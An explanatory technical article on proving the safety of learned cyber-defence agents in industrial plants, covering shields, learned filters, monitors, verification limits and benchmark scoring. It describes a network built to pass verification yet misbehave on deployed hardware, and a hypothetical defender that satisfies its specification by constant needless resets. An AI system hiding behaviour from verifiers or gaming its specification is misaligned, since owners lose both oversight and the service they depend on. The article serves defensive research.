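The error margin is a 99th percentile, not a worst case. If the twin performs as well in use as it did on the recordings, one forecast in a hundred will be wrong by more than the margin. BALLAST changes addresses 22.5 times an hour, which would mean about five such forecasts a day. Most would do no harm, since the guard band adds some protection and the process is usually far from its limits, but nothing limits how large these errors can be.

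The twin is also an unverified neural network. A verification program could calculate the range of its forecasts over a set of inputs, as in a single-step check, but not how far those forecasts are from the real plant's behaviour, because that would require the exact equations that the twin replaces.

Wear makes the errors larger. When the researchers gave the twin a pump efficiency that was off by 10%, one violation occurred in 50 runs. With errors in both the pump and the valve, there were five, as many as under RL-MTD.

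The filter is also limited by its ten-second forecast, which is long enough for an address change, whose effects last a fraction of a second, but too short for a reset. If the same filter checked a 60-second reset of the example tank's PLC with the water at 745 mm, it would permit the reset, because the water could be at 755 mm after ten seconds, which is still below 800 mm with both margins added. By the end of the reset, however, the water could reach 805 mm. A rule proved from an invariant does not have this limit, because it covers everything that follows the action.

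Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that their margin "does not constitute a proof of safety". They defend the design by arguing that methods with proofs need a known model of the process, and in many plants the only available model is learned. Their filter replaces frequent small violations with rare ones, whose likelihood they estimate from data.

This is a reasonable argument for the parts of a plant that are hard to describe with equations, but it is weaker for the tanks. The mass-balance check already contains the equation for a tank's volume, and the researchers wrote a simulator from known physics. An engineer could probably prove a rule for the water levels and keep the twin for the chemistry. All five of RL-MTD's violations concerned only the pH.

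It is also unclear how much the twin contributes. The researchers acknowledge they did not compare it with a much simpler filter that blocks changes whenever the process is currently close to a limit. Such a filter might work just as well, and its rule would be far easier to verify.

### A guarantee that rests on training

The power-grid study *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* claims mathematical guarantees for a policy that runs without a filter in use. The attacker cuts the output of up to four generators, and the policy must keep voltages within 5% of normal and power lines below their limits by charging or discharging large batteries.

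During training, an optimisation program finds the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposes. At first, the simulated grid carries out this corrected action. Over 100,000 steps, training gradually shifts to the policy's own proposals, while penalties for breaking limits teach the policy to respect them. The finished policy runs without the correction, which would be too slow in an emergency, and takes 0.21 milliseconds per decision.

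The paper proves that, with large enough penalties, violations stay below any chosen tolerance. The proof depends on several conditions:

- **A smooth policy.** The theorem requires a function that is twice differentiable. The policy's network uses ReLU, which has a corner at zero, so the theorem does not apply to the network that the researchers trained.
- **Training that has settled.** The bound holds at stationary points, where small changes to the network no longer improve the training objective. The researchers stopped after 200,000 iterations, when the reward had levelled off, which does not establish that training had reached such a point.
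- **A tolerance.** Even where the theorem applies, it permits small violations.

The strongest evidence is therefore that the policy met every constraint in all 500 simulated test scenarios. If these scenarios were independent and typical of real attacks, this result would put the failure rate below 0.6% with 95% confidence. This is good performance, but it does not establish the "guaranteed constraint satisfaction" that the paper describes.

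The policy has only two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the 2026 verification competition included networks that predict power-grid settings, so an engineer could try to verify the finished policy directly. That would be more convincing than a theorem about how it was trained. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a way to do this. The formula that ModelPlex derives from a proof can serve as a monitor, a shield or the specification for the neural network. If the network is proved to meet that specification, it can run without a filter.

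### What happens when the filter blocks an action

Every filter needs a fallback action to replace any action it blocks. An older design called Simplex, which Mitsch and Platzer adopt for their monitors, pairs a complex, unverified controller with a simple one that engineers trust. A monitor checks the complex controller and, if a test fails, switches to the simple one, which on a train applies the brakes.

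The switch has to happen while the fallback can still keep the system safe, and the fallback has to work even though the model has just turned out to be wrong. Mitsch and Platzer point out that this is possible only if there is a known limit on how far the real system deviates from the model.

When the filter blocks a change, BALLAST falls back to leaving the addresses as they are. This adds no disturbance, and skipping one change reduces security only slightly. However, the fallback can become permanent without anyone noticing. In the tests with the most wear, the share of hostile probes that BALLAST detected fell from 94% to 78% because the filter blocked more changes. The researchers warn that such a plant "loses security silently while appearing safe". An attacker might also exploit the filter by holding the first tank at 770 mm. This would trigger no level alarm, but the forecast would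 be too close to the limit, so the filter would block every further address change.

For a defender that resets controllers, doing nothing can be worse than resetting. In the earlier example of an alarm at 750 mm, the rule forbids a reset, but waiting lets the tank overflow if the alarm is real.

A third action can resolve this dilemma. Suppose the defender can close the tank's inlet through a separately wired relay that the attacker cannot reach over the network, and that closing it takes 10 seconds. From 750 mm, the water can rise to at most 760 mm before the inlet closes. The defender can then reset the PLC whether or not the alarm is real, because the water can only fall during the next 60 seconds.

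If the water falls by at most 1 mm per second, closing the inlet first makes a reset safe from any level between 570 and 790 mm. This disrupts the inflow for at least 70 seconds at every alarm, including false ones, so the process downstream has to tolerate the disruption.

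## Why proofs become infeasible as policies and plants grow

The example tank has one controller, and the KTH network has three hosts and two PLCs. A real plant may have dozens of each. The computation needed for a proof grows with the size of the policy's neural network, the number of inputs to that network, the number of states the plant and its computers can be in, and how much of that state the defender cannot see. These factors add computation in different ways, so a method that addresses one often does not help with the others.

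### The size of the neural network

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, trace this result to Reluplex, a verification program from 2017. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For example, a program can check a counterexample by running the network on it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for solving one would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody has found one.

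The proof of this result turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a neural network. Each variable in the puzzle is 0 or 1, and each clause offers three ways to satisfy it, such as "$x_1$ is 1, or $x_2$ is 1, or $x_3$ is 0". A single neuron can test that clause:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_1 - x_2)$$

Each clause of the puzzle has a neuron that outputs 1 if the variables break the clause and 0 if they satisfy it. Adding up these outputs gives the number of broken clauses, and a few more neurons reject inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when the total can be zero. Ladner and colleagues included 100 networks built on this principle in the 2026 verification competition. Because the right answers are known in advance, these networks can expose faulty verification programs.

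Because the verification problem is NP-complete, a program that always reaches a verdict will probably be very slow on some networks. We can infer little from this about any particular trained policy, which is unlikely to contain a hard logic puzzle. The result also does not apply to methods that may answer "unknown", such as linear bounds without splitting, which run in polynomial time.

Having few inputs also makes a network easier to verify. The KTH policy's 256 hidden neurons have about $10^{77}$ combinations of on and off, but most of these can never occur. If the neurons are ReLUs, each neuron in the first layer switches along a flat boundary in the space of the six packet counts. The 128 boundaries can divide that space into at most

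$$\sum_{i=0}^{6} \binom{128}{i} \approx 5.7 \times 10^{9}$$

regions. The second layer can divide each region into the same number of pieces again, so at most about $3 \times 10^{19}$ combinations can occur. This is still too many to list, but a good bound can rule out huge numbers of them at once.

Larger networks sometimes take longer to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of six image classifiers in which the verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 queries. It timed out on 5% of them. The share was 6.6% for one classifier and 14.3% for a wider version of the same network. For another pair, widening the network made no difference.

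Memory is a separate limit. The fastest programs work only if the network and their own calculations fit on one graphics processor. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the weights of one layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs take up about 4 GB. They divided the work between two processors, which halved the peak memory on each. But their method used interval bounds for some intermediate results, and for a six-layer network this shifted the final bounds by almost 800, which would be far larger than most networks' scores. Dividing only the stored weights left the bounds unchanged but reduced peak memory by only 34–39%.

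Extra hardware also helps little when the work grows exponentially. If each further split doubles the number of pieces to check, doubling the number of processors allows only one more split in the same time.

### The number of inputs

Dividing each of the KTH defender's six inputs into four parts gave 4,096 boxes. With 30 hosts and 10 PLCs, the defender would read 41 packet counts, one for each component plus a total, and dividing each count into four parts would give about $5 \times 10^{24}$ boxes. The particle-filter version, which receives a probability for each possible condition of each component, would grow from 34 inputs to 522.

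Verification programs can split on neurons instead of inputs, with one branch assuming that a neuron is on and the other that it is off. The number of branches then depends on how many neurons can switch, not the number of inputs, which is how programs handle images with thousands of pixels. But 50 neurons that can switch already allow up to about $10^{15}$ branches. A large plant's defender could have both many inputs and many such neurons, and the program would then need bounds tight enough to prove the rule after only a few splits.

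### The number of states

A closed-loop check also has to cover the computers that the defender protects. Le and Stadler's model combines five stages of intrusion per host, two conditions per process and the attacker's last choice of host and process targets. With $h$ hosts and $p$ processes, the number of states is at most

$$5^h \times 2^p \times (h+2)(p+1)$$

| Hosts | Processes | Maximum number of states |
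|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 7,500 |
| 5 | 3 | 700,000 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 million |
| 10 | 5 | 22.5 billion |
| 30 | 10 | $3.4 \times 10^{26}$ |

A plant with 30 hosts and 10 processes has about $10^{24}$ combinations of host and process states, and including the attacker's last action multiplies this by 352. COOL-MC, which builds a Markov chain from a trained policy, failed at about three million states on a laptop. A server with a thousand times the memory might reach three billion, which is still too few for 10 hosts and 5 processes.

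None of these figures includes the water levels. Recording the level of each of ten tanks in 10 mm steps from 500 to 800 mm would multiply the last figure by $8 \times 10^{14}$.

Engineers can verify a system with a very large number of states, such as a computer chip, when its structure is regular enough for short formulas to describe whole sets of states. A neural network that combines the readings from every host in every decision tends to destroy that regularity.

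Estimating the state also gets harder as plants grow. Le and Stadler point out that the computation needed for an exact belief update grows with the square of the number of states. Each update covers about 56 million combinations of old and new state when there are 7,500 states, and about $10^{53}$ for the largest plant in the table.

### What the defender cannot see

Partial observation makes some questions undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case correctly, however long it runs. In 1999, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this for POMDPs, the models in which a defender sees only part of the state. They showed that it is undecidable whether any policy can reach a goal with more than a given probability when there is no time limit. An example is whether some defender can remove an intruder with a probability above 99% before the tank leaves its safe envelope.

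The result is less of an obstacle for plants than it seems, because several related safety questions remain decidable:

- **A time limit.** With finitely many states, actions and observations and a fixed number of decisions, there are only finitely many policies to compare. Le and Stadler use this fact to show that their problem has a best policy. Finding it is another matter. Even if the defender could distinguish only two observations, 100 decisions would allow about $10^{30}$ different histories.
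- **Certainty instead of a probability.** To find out whether the defender can keep the plant safe in every case, a program can track the set of states the system might be in, as some shields do. The six-state tank game has 63 such sets. A model with 7,500 states has about $10^{2258}$, although most of them may never arise.
- **A policy that is already trained.** The undecidable question concerns all possible policies. If a policy has no memory and the model of the plant and attacker is finite, a program can calculate the probability of failure from a Markov chain, as COOL-MC does.

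A defender with memory is harder to check. Many designs for partly visible systems use a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from one decision to the next. Marzari and colleagues explain that a proof should cover every hidden state that a real history could produce, but nobody has a practical way to describe that set exactly. Existing methods usually enclose it in a larger set, so the verification program may report a violation from a hidden state that could never occur.

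### Defenders that read the network as a graph

The KTH policy expects a fixed list of inputs, so adding a host means training a new policy. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) shows that listing the same machines in a different order can make this kind of policy perform no better than chance.

They trained defenders that use a graph neural network instead. Each machine is a node, and each connection is an edge. In every layer, a node combines its own numbers with the average of its neighbours' numbers, so after two layers its numbers reflect machines up to two connections away. The same small network then scores the possible actions on each node, so a new machine only adds a few more scores. In one simulated environment, these defenders scored more than four times as high as earlier designs and still did well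 when the number of machines changed.

This flexibility makes it much harder to say what a proof should cover, because a rule such as "never reset a PLC whose neighbour is already down" would ideally hold for every network the defender might meet. In *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved that no algorithm can verify such requirements in general when the graph neural network produces one output for a whole graph, which can be any size. They also proved that verification is possible when the output is for a single node and the number of neighbours per node is limited.

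Later work has filled in much of the picture for networks that add up their neighbours' numbers. *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* covers several types of neuron, and Sälzer (2026), in *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard*, adds a new result and reviews the others:

| What the graph neural network uses | Difficulty of verification |
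|---|---|
| Neighbours only, with a limit on their number | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Neighbours only, simple node labels, outputs capped at 1 | PSPACE-complete |
| Neighbours only, simple node labels, ordinary ReLU | Undecidable |
| Neighbours and a sum over the whole graph in the same layer, outputs capped at 1 | Undecidable |
| Neighbours only, finite-precision arithmetic | PSPACE-complete |
| Neighbours and a sum over the whole graph, finite-precision arithmetic | NEXPTIME-complete |

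PSPACE-complete problems need only a moderate amount of memory but are probably harder than NP-complete ones. NEXPTIME-complete problems are harder still and provably cannot be solved in polynomial time.

Sälzer shows that limiting the number of neighbours does not help much, because the problem is already this hard when each node has at most three. Sälzer's proof uses a graph neural network that accepts a graph only if the graph records a successful run of a given computer program. Each node stores the start and end of one stretch of the run, and its two children do the same for the two halves of that stretch. A tree with 50 levels below the root can therefore record a run of $2^{50}$ steps, and the network needs about 50 layers to check it.

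These results do not transfer directly to King and colleagues' defenders, which average the values from neighbouring nodes instead of adding them. One of the designs also combines information from the whole graph, because a machine's score would otherwise depend only on what lies within a few connections of it. Even if each score depended only on nearby machines, the choice of action would still depend on the whole network, because the defender compares every machine's score.

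An engineer who needs a proof for one plant can avoid the undecidable cases. If the list of machines and connections is fixed, a graph neural network becomes an ordinary network with a fixed number of inputs, which the usual verification programs can in principle check. The proof then covers only that list. Ten machines have 45 possible connections and so about $3.5 \times 10^{13}$ possible layouts, too many to check in advance. The engineer would have to repeat the proof whenever the plant's network changed, which removes much of the reason for using a graph neural network.

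### Transformers and language-model agents

Transformers, the networks behind language models, cause two further problems. Marzari and colleagues note that a transformer's attention mechanism, which sets how much each part of the input affects the others, is not made up of flat pieces as a ReLU network is. The second problem is that transformers read histories of varying length.

The largest network in the 2026 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the benchmark for transformers used versions with only 68,000 to 76,000. Their designers cut the layers to two or three and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. These classifiers correctly labelled only about 60% of ordinary test images.

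GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as the transformers in that benchmark. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses GPT-2, an older model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers, but certifies only the attention in individual early layers. In the second layer, with inputs changed by at most 0.001, the best method certified 48% of the cases tested, compared with 0.2% for the standard linear bounds. These results fall far short of proving what the model would write, let alone which machine an agent would reset.

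An agent that runs for months also reads an ever-growing log. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) looks for guarantees that hold for inputs of any length. Its models all had two layers of width 64 and were not pretrained. For models with gates, which control how much the model remembers at each step, none of the methods it tried gave such a guarantee. It is not known whether another method of fixed size could do so.

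Another approach is to leave the language model unverified and prove properties only of a smaller network that classifies its output. In one competition benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters classifies them. The proof covers a box drawn around the numbers for a sentence and a set of its paraphrases, but not paraphrases that fall outside the box.

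*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes matching types of transformer with simpler mathematical machines whose abilities are well understood. This could show what a given design can and cannot compute, but it would not prove that a particular trained agent is safe. For now, any guarantee about a language-model defender has to come from limiting the actions it can take.

### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

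Most verification programs prove something about a network that calculates with exact real numbers. The computer in the plant uses floating-point numbers, which it rounds to a fixed number of digits. With rounding, the order of a sum can change its result. In standard double precision with downward rounding,

$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1$$

Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on the hardware or vary between runs, and the order can change the rounded result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that bounds on a network's exact output need not contain the output that the deployed program calculates. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not solve this, because the proof would still be about the exact network rather than the deployed program.

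For an honestly trained policy, the differences between the exact network's outputs and those computed on hardware are usually tiny, and they matter only when two actions have almost the same score. A malicious builder can make them matter much more. Szász and colleagues showed that such a network can behave well in theory and badly on particular hardware, and every verification program they tested missed the difference. A plant owner who buys a trained defender from a supplier therefore cannot rely only on a proof about the exact network.

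An engineer can require the permitted action to outscore the alternatives by more than the largest possible rounding error, if someone can calculate that error for the actual hardware. The error is easier to bound in fixed-point arithmetic, because its numbers are evenly spaced. A policy as small as the KTH one could probably use fixed-point arithmetic with little loss of accuracy.

Rounding also makes it hard to judge verification programs. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it broke the rule to within a small tolerance. This meant that one program could prove a rule, another could present a counterexample to it, and both could count as right. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the input to lie exactly within the stated range. They then ran the network on it in one fixed software environment:

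- If the output broke the rule exactly, the counterexample was valid, and any program that had claimed a proof was wrong.
- If the output broke the rule only when they allowed an error of 0.0001, the program still received full points, but the counterexample did not count against anyone else's proof.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

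Ordinary programming mistakes cause errors too. The program nnenum, which won the first competition in 2020, gave 58 wrong or unsupported answers, compared with NeuralSAT's 94. A newcomer called Agate gave 955, partly because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. The competition now includes networks with hidden counterexamples to catch programs that wrongly report a proof. A better long-term remedy would be for each program to write out its proof so that a small, independent checker can confirm it, which the organisers hope to require eventually.

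### Retraining

Retraining a policy voids its proofs, and a cyber defender is likely to need retraining often. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) studied attackers that learn new techniques in a simulated office network. The defender normally detected 95% of break-ins. The researchers then gave the attacker a stealthier method, which the defender detected only 10% of the time, and the ability to flood machines with traffic. Retraining the defender against these techniques made it much more effective against them, and it remained effective against the old attackers.

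Repeating single-step checks after each round of retraining may take minutes, but some of the closed-loop proofs described earlier took hours. The new network may also fail a check that the old one passed, as the video policy Pensieve did. The owner would then have to choose between a verified defender that misses the latest attacks and an unverified one that catches them.

### Simpler policies

One remedy is to train a large network and then distil it by training a simpler policy to imitate it. A popular choice is a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a packet count exceeds 400. Each path through the tree covers a box of inputs and ends in an action, so a program can check an action rule one box at a time. For a tree with 1,000 paths, this takes 1,000 simple comparisons, and the program doesn't have to compute bounds on neurons.

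However, the tree is a different policy and may defend less well. Each question in the tree tests only one input, so the tree can only approximate a sloping boundary with steps. Suppose alarm strength and the water's nearness to its limit are both measured from 0 to 1, and the original network resets a PLC whenever the first exceeds the second. A tree that approximates this boundary with 25 equal steps still chooses a different action on 1% of the inputs. With six inputs, a tree may need a great many paths to match the network as closely. Simplifying the policy also does not reduce the number of states in the plant.

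Behaviour trees are another option, arranging conditions and actions in a hierarchy that a person can read. Potteiger and colleagues cite earlier studies that used them to switch between learned defence policies. An engineer could verify the switching rules like ordinary software and add a new policy without changing the old ones. But each learned policy would still need its own proof, and switching between policies during an incident could produce a sequence of resets that no single policy would produce.

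Engineers can also keep the neural network and train it to be easy to verify, as in the method that reduced one navigation proof from 412 seconds to 2.3. This can make the network less accurate, as the image classifiers in Ladner and colleagues' timeout test show. A network trained to withstand changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255 in every pixel classified 84% of ordinary images correctly. The same design trained to withstand changes of 8 levels classified 57% correctly, although α,β-CROWN timed out on far fewer questions about it. A defender trained to ignore small changes in traffic might similarly be harder to trick into a reset but slower to notice a careful intruder.

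### Simpler models of the plant

Abstraction reduces the number of states by leaving out details. If all 30 hosts in the large plant were interchangeable, the model would need to record only how many are at each stage of intrusion. There are 46,376 ways to divide 30 hosts among five stages, and 11 possible numbers of corrupted processes. Multiplying these gives about 510,000 states instead of $10^{24}$, before counting the attacker's last action, and a laptop could handle that many.

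The reduced model no longer distinguishes one host from another, which would be a mistake if only the engineering workstation can reprogram a PLC. An engineer could count the workstations separately from the operator screens, but each such distinction makes the model larger again. A policy that reads a separate packet count for each host may also treat identical hosts differently, and the reduced model would then have to allow for every way it might do so.

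In a compositional proof, an engineer divides the plant into parts and proves each part safe under assumptions about the rest. For ten separate tanks, the engineer can prove for each one that a reset between 560 and 740 mm is safe, without considering the $8 \times 10^{14}$ combinations of levels.

Proving each tank safe separately becomes harder when the tanks affect each other. Suppose resetting one tank's PLC can send extra water into the next tank and double its drift to 2 mm per second. A 60-second reset of the second PLC could then move the level by 120 mm, so the permitted range would shrink to 620–680 mm. An analysis of both tanks together might show that the extra water rarely arrives and allow a wider range at other times, but separate proofs have to assume the faster drift throughout. This worst case may also be more likely than it looks, because the defender's full reset restarts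 both PLCs at once.

### Accepting a small error

Probabilistic methods save time by examining samples instead of covering every case. Marzari and colleagues compare programs that try to find all the inputs for which a policy makes an unsafe choice. Finding all of them exactly is even harder than finding one counterexample. On an aircraft-collision benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. PREMAP, which is approximate but sound, found 91% of the unsafe region in 13 seconds. RF-ProVe, a sampling method, found about as much in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

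Such a map is useful for deciding where a policy needs more training. Relying on it alone to block unsafe actions would be risky, because both of the faster methods missed about 9% of the unsafe region. An error rate measured over random inputs is also a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can choose the input. If an intruder can steer the packet counts into the missed region, the defender may make the unsafe choice every time.

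### What a shield avoids

A shield checks only the proposed action, so it does the same amount of work for the KTH policy as for a language model with 175 billion parameters. Rounding errors in the policy do not matter either, although the shield's own program still has to be correct.

Someone still has to calculate which actions are safe, and this calculation grows with the plant. Marzari and colleagues therefore describe such methods as shifting the burden of verification rather than removing it. The safety game for the network of five machines had 150,000 positions. Each extra machine with five possible conditions multiplies this by five, so a game with 30 machines would have about $4.5 \times 10^{22}$ positions even if nothing else changed. If the shield cannot see the full state, it may also have to consider sets of positions, which are vastly more numerous.

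A shield that enforces only physical limits can avoid much of this growth. The rule that a reset may start only between 560 and 740 mm does not depend on how many hosts the attacker controls, so the proof can ignore the number of office computers. With ten independent tanks, the shield makes at most ten comparisons before each decision. For tanks joined by pipes and pumps, an engineer must choose between separate rules with narrow ranges and a joint proof that becomes harder with each added tank.

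## What a proof assumes and how the assumptions fail

The rule for the example tank lets a reset of the PLC start only when the water is between 560 and 740 mm deep. The arithmetic behind it is simple, but whether the rule protects a real tank depends on five premises:

1. Keeping the water between 500 and 800 mm captures what the owner means by not disrupting the plant.
2. The real tank matches the model, so the level changes by at most 1 mm per second and a reset takes at most 60 seconds.
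3. Attackers cannot do anything that the model leaves out.
4. The defender knows the water level when it acts.
5. The software running in the plant is the software that the engineer verified.

If all five assumptions hold, no reset can push the water out of its safe envelope. If any of them fails, the proof's arithmetic is still correct but may no longer apply to the tank.

Fulton and colleagues note that proofs about physical systems usually assume that the state of the world, the possible behaviour of everyone in it, and the effects of each action are known. They argue that all of these assumptions fail in real autonomous systems. Rounding and retraining can also make the running software differ from what was verified, as the previous section explained. A partial remedy is to record a checksum of the verified file and compare it with the installed file's checksum whenever the defender starts.

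### Whether the specification captures disruption

A specification is usually a measurable proxy for what the owner wants. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) warn in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a proxy can agree with human judgement in normal situations but stop agreeing once software optimises for it. In Hsain and Almuhammadi's 13-link network, for example, the defender never broke its safety requirement but kept only 22.7% of the machines clean.

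The tank example has the same weakness. A defender could keep the water within its limits by resetting the PLC every 180 seconds, but the PLC would then be out of action for a third of the time, which few owners would consider undisrupted operation.

People can read a written specification and correct it. An owner who notices constant resets can add a limit of, say, ten a day. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers routinely write safety specifications when they use automated methods to design controllers, whereas a requirement such as "never give harmful advice" is much harder to formalise. Most of a plant's requirements are the easier kind, but no proof can establish that the list is complete.

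### Whether the model matches the plant

A plant changes after the engineer has modelled it. Pumps wear, valves stick and contractors replace parts. In the BALLAST tests, model errors of this kind led to violations despite the filter. If a software update lengthens the PLC's restart from 60 to 75 seconds, a reset that starts at 740 mm can take the water to 815 mm.

A safety model needs true limits more than precise predictions, as Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Some errors are therefore harmless. For example, a model that gives 50 degrees as the upper limit on a temperature can be right without predicting the temperature itself. The same is true of the tank's limit of 1 mm per second. A worn inlet pump that delivers less water only makes the limit on rising water more cautious than necessary, but a larger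 replacement pump may make the water rise faster than the limit.

Fulton and colleagues recommend checking a model's assumptions continually while the system runs, as Mitsch and Platzer's model monitor does. Such a check helps only if the mismatch shows up early enough for a fallback to work. Suppose the fallback is the separately wired relay that closes the tank's inlet in 10 seconds, and the monitor has its own level sensor because the PLC is restarting. Two faults then turn out differently:

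- A new pump raises the water by 1.5 mm per second. Ten seconds into a reset that started at 740 mm, the level is 755 mm, although the model allows at most 750. The relay closes the inlet over the next 10 seconds, and the water peaks at a safe 770 mm.
- The PLC takes 75 seconds to restart. Nothing looks wrong until the 60 seconds are up, when the water may already be at 800 mm. It can reach 810 mm before the inlet closes.

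To cover the slow restart as well, the engineer would have to lower the starting limit from 740 to 730 mm.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for the errors that remain. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps stays safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

A policy that makes one decision every 30 seconds takes 2,880 steps a day. Staying safe for a day with 99.9% probability requires the model to be wrong in at most about one step in 2.9 million. Establishing that error rate by observation alone would take years, so choosing limits that the equipment physically cannot exceed is more practical.

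### Attackers outside the model

Attackers have good reason to look for what the model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that hackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover.

Attackers may also deceive the defender. *Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) showed on an industrial testbed that an adaptive attacker could harm a process while evading learned intrusion detectors. An attacker could also send suspicious traffic to provoke needless resets. The 180-second gap and the limits on the water level would prevent a spill, but the attacker could still keep the PLC out of action for a third of the time. A limit of ten resets a day would stop this, but the attacker could use up all ten with false alarms before starting the real attack, and an operator would then have to approve the eleventh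 reset.

The best way to guard against a failed assumption about the attacker is to assume less. For people whose behaviour is hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a set of possible behaviours and writing a proof that covers all of them. Safety games already treat the attacker this way. The rule for resets assumes even less, because it relies only on how fast the pumps and valves can move the water.

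Another response is to detect unfamiliar situations with an out-of-distribution monitor, which compares the current situation with the training data. Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, built one for a defender in CAGE Challenge 2, a simulated company network. They recorded 10,000 episodes of 100 steps for each of two known attackers. The monitor raises an alarm when an action taken in one state leads to a next state that never followed that state and action in the recordings.

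When the attacker switched from exploring the network to heading straight for the critical server, the monitor raised an alarm at the next step. Without a switch, it raised false alarms in 15 of 1,000 episodes against the exploring attacker and one of 1,000 against the direct attacker. When Samaddar and colleagues also counted transitions with a recorded probability below one in 100,000 as unfamiliar, it raised false alarms in all 1,000 episodes against the exploring attacker and 782 against the direct one.

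The fallback is the main problem for a plant. After an alarm, this defender restores the affected machine to an earlier safe state, much like a reset. At one decision every 30 seconds, 15 false alarms in 1,000 episodes would cause a needless reset about every 2.3 days, and an attacker could trigger more by behaving strangely. The fallback therefore has to either obey the same limits as every other action or call an operator. The monitor also cannot detect a new attack that causes only familiar transitions.

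### Falsified sensors

A correct filter can approve a harmful action if it receives a false reading. Ordinary sensor error is easy to allow for. If the reading $m$ is always within $e$ millimetres of the true level, a reset is safe when

$$560 + e \le m \le 740 - e$$

An error of 20 mm narrows the permitted range from 560–740 to 580–720 mm. This is the largest error at which the filter still permits a reset at every normal level, because a true level of 700 mm can then read as 720 mm. With an error of 90 mm, the filter would permit a reset only at a reading of exactly 650 mm, and with any larger error it would never permit one.

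No margin is large enough if an attacker can make the sensor report any value. If the water is at 790 mm and the attacker makes the sensor report 650 mm, the filter approves the reset and the water can reach 850 mm.

One defence is to install three independent sensors and use the middle reading. If the attacker controls only one sensor, the middle reading can't fall outside the range of the two unaltered readings, so it is still within 20 mm of the true level. An attacker who controls two sensors can falsify the middle reading. BALLAST's mass-balance check makes falsification harder, because the attacker also has to falsify the flow readings to match.

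The defender can also rely for a short time on the last trustworthy reading. Suppose that reading was 650 mm, accurate to within 20 mm, and the level changes by at most 1 mm per second. After $t$ seconds, the water is between $630 - t$ and $670 + t$ mm, so a reset is safe for the next 70 seconds. After that, the filter must block resets until it receives another trustworthy reading.

A water gauge is simple to test, unlike a model of the world that software builds by machine learning, as in a self-driving car. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) present the view that nobody can assure the accuracy of such a model. The defender's estimate of which computers an attacker controls has a similar problem, since it comes from noisy traffic and a model of past attacks. This is a reason to base safety rules on the water level wherever possible and use the intrusion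 estimate only to choose among safe actions.

### Whether a safe defender is also a good one

Proofs about the water do not show how well the defender contains attacks, so designers measure this on benchmarks. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, November 2026) audits CAGE Challenge 4, a widely used benchmark in which a team of software agents defends a simulated company network. The score starts at zero and falls when simulated users lose work or cannot reach services, or when the attacker disrupts operations. It also falls by one point for every command to restore a machine, although the benchmark's published reward tables omit this penalty.

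A restore takes five steps. If an agent receives a new command while it is still busy, the simulator discards the command without reporting an error, but still charges for a discarded restore. The two defenders that other researchers usually compare against avoid this by checking whether an agent is busy. One is KEEP, the graph-based defender by King and colleagues, and the other is H-MARL Expert, which divides decisions between a high-level policy and several lower-level ones. Rice and colleagues ran both for 100 episodes with the check on and off, and also against an attacker that concentrates on causing damage:

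| Test | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attacker, check on | −187 | −136 |
| Standard attacker, check off | −287 | −282 |
| Damage-focused attacker, check on | −1,116 | −843 |

Without the check, H-MARL Expert lost another 146 points, although it carried out the same actions in all 100 episodes. About half of its new total came from penalties for commands that had no effect on the network. The score can therefore change a lot while the quality of the defence stays the same.

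Small differences between scores may also be due to chance. The official test fixes the random choices of the simulated network but not those of the policy, and the scores of two identical policies differed by up to 14.9 points. The top two entries on the competition's leaderboard were only 4.65 points apart.

For a plant, the most important figure is how often the defender restores healthy machines. KEEP carried out about 77 restores per episode of 500 steps, and the attacker was present on the machine in only 45.6% of them. The other 42 or so were needless, about one every 12 steps. The benchmark deducts one point for each, but in a plant many could interrupt a controller. Rice and colleagues also counted a restore as correct if the defender had seen any sign of an intrusion since it last cleaned the machine. By that measure, 71.6% of the same restores were correct, so readers cannot interpret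 a published figure of this kind without its definition.

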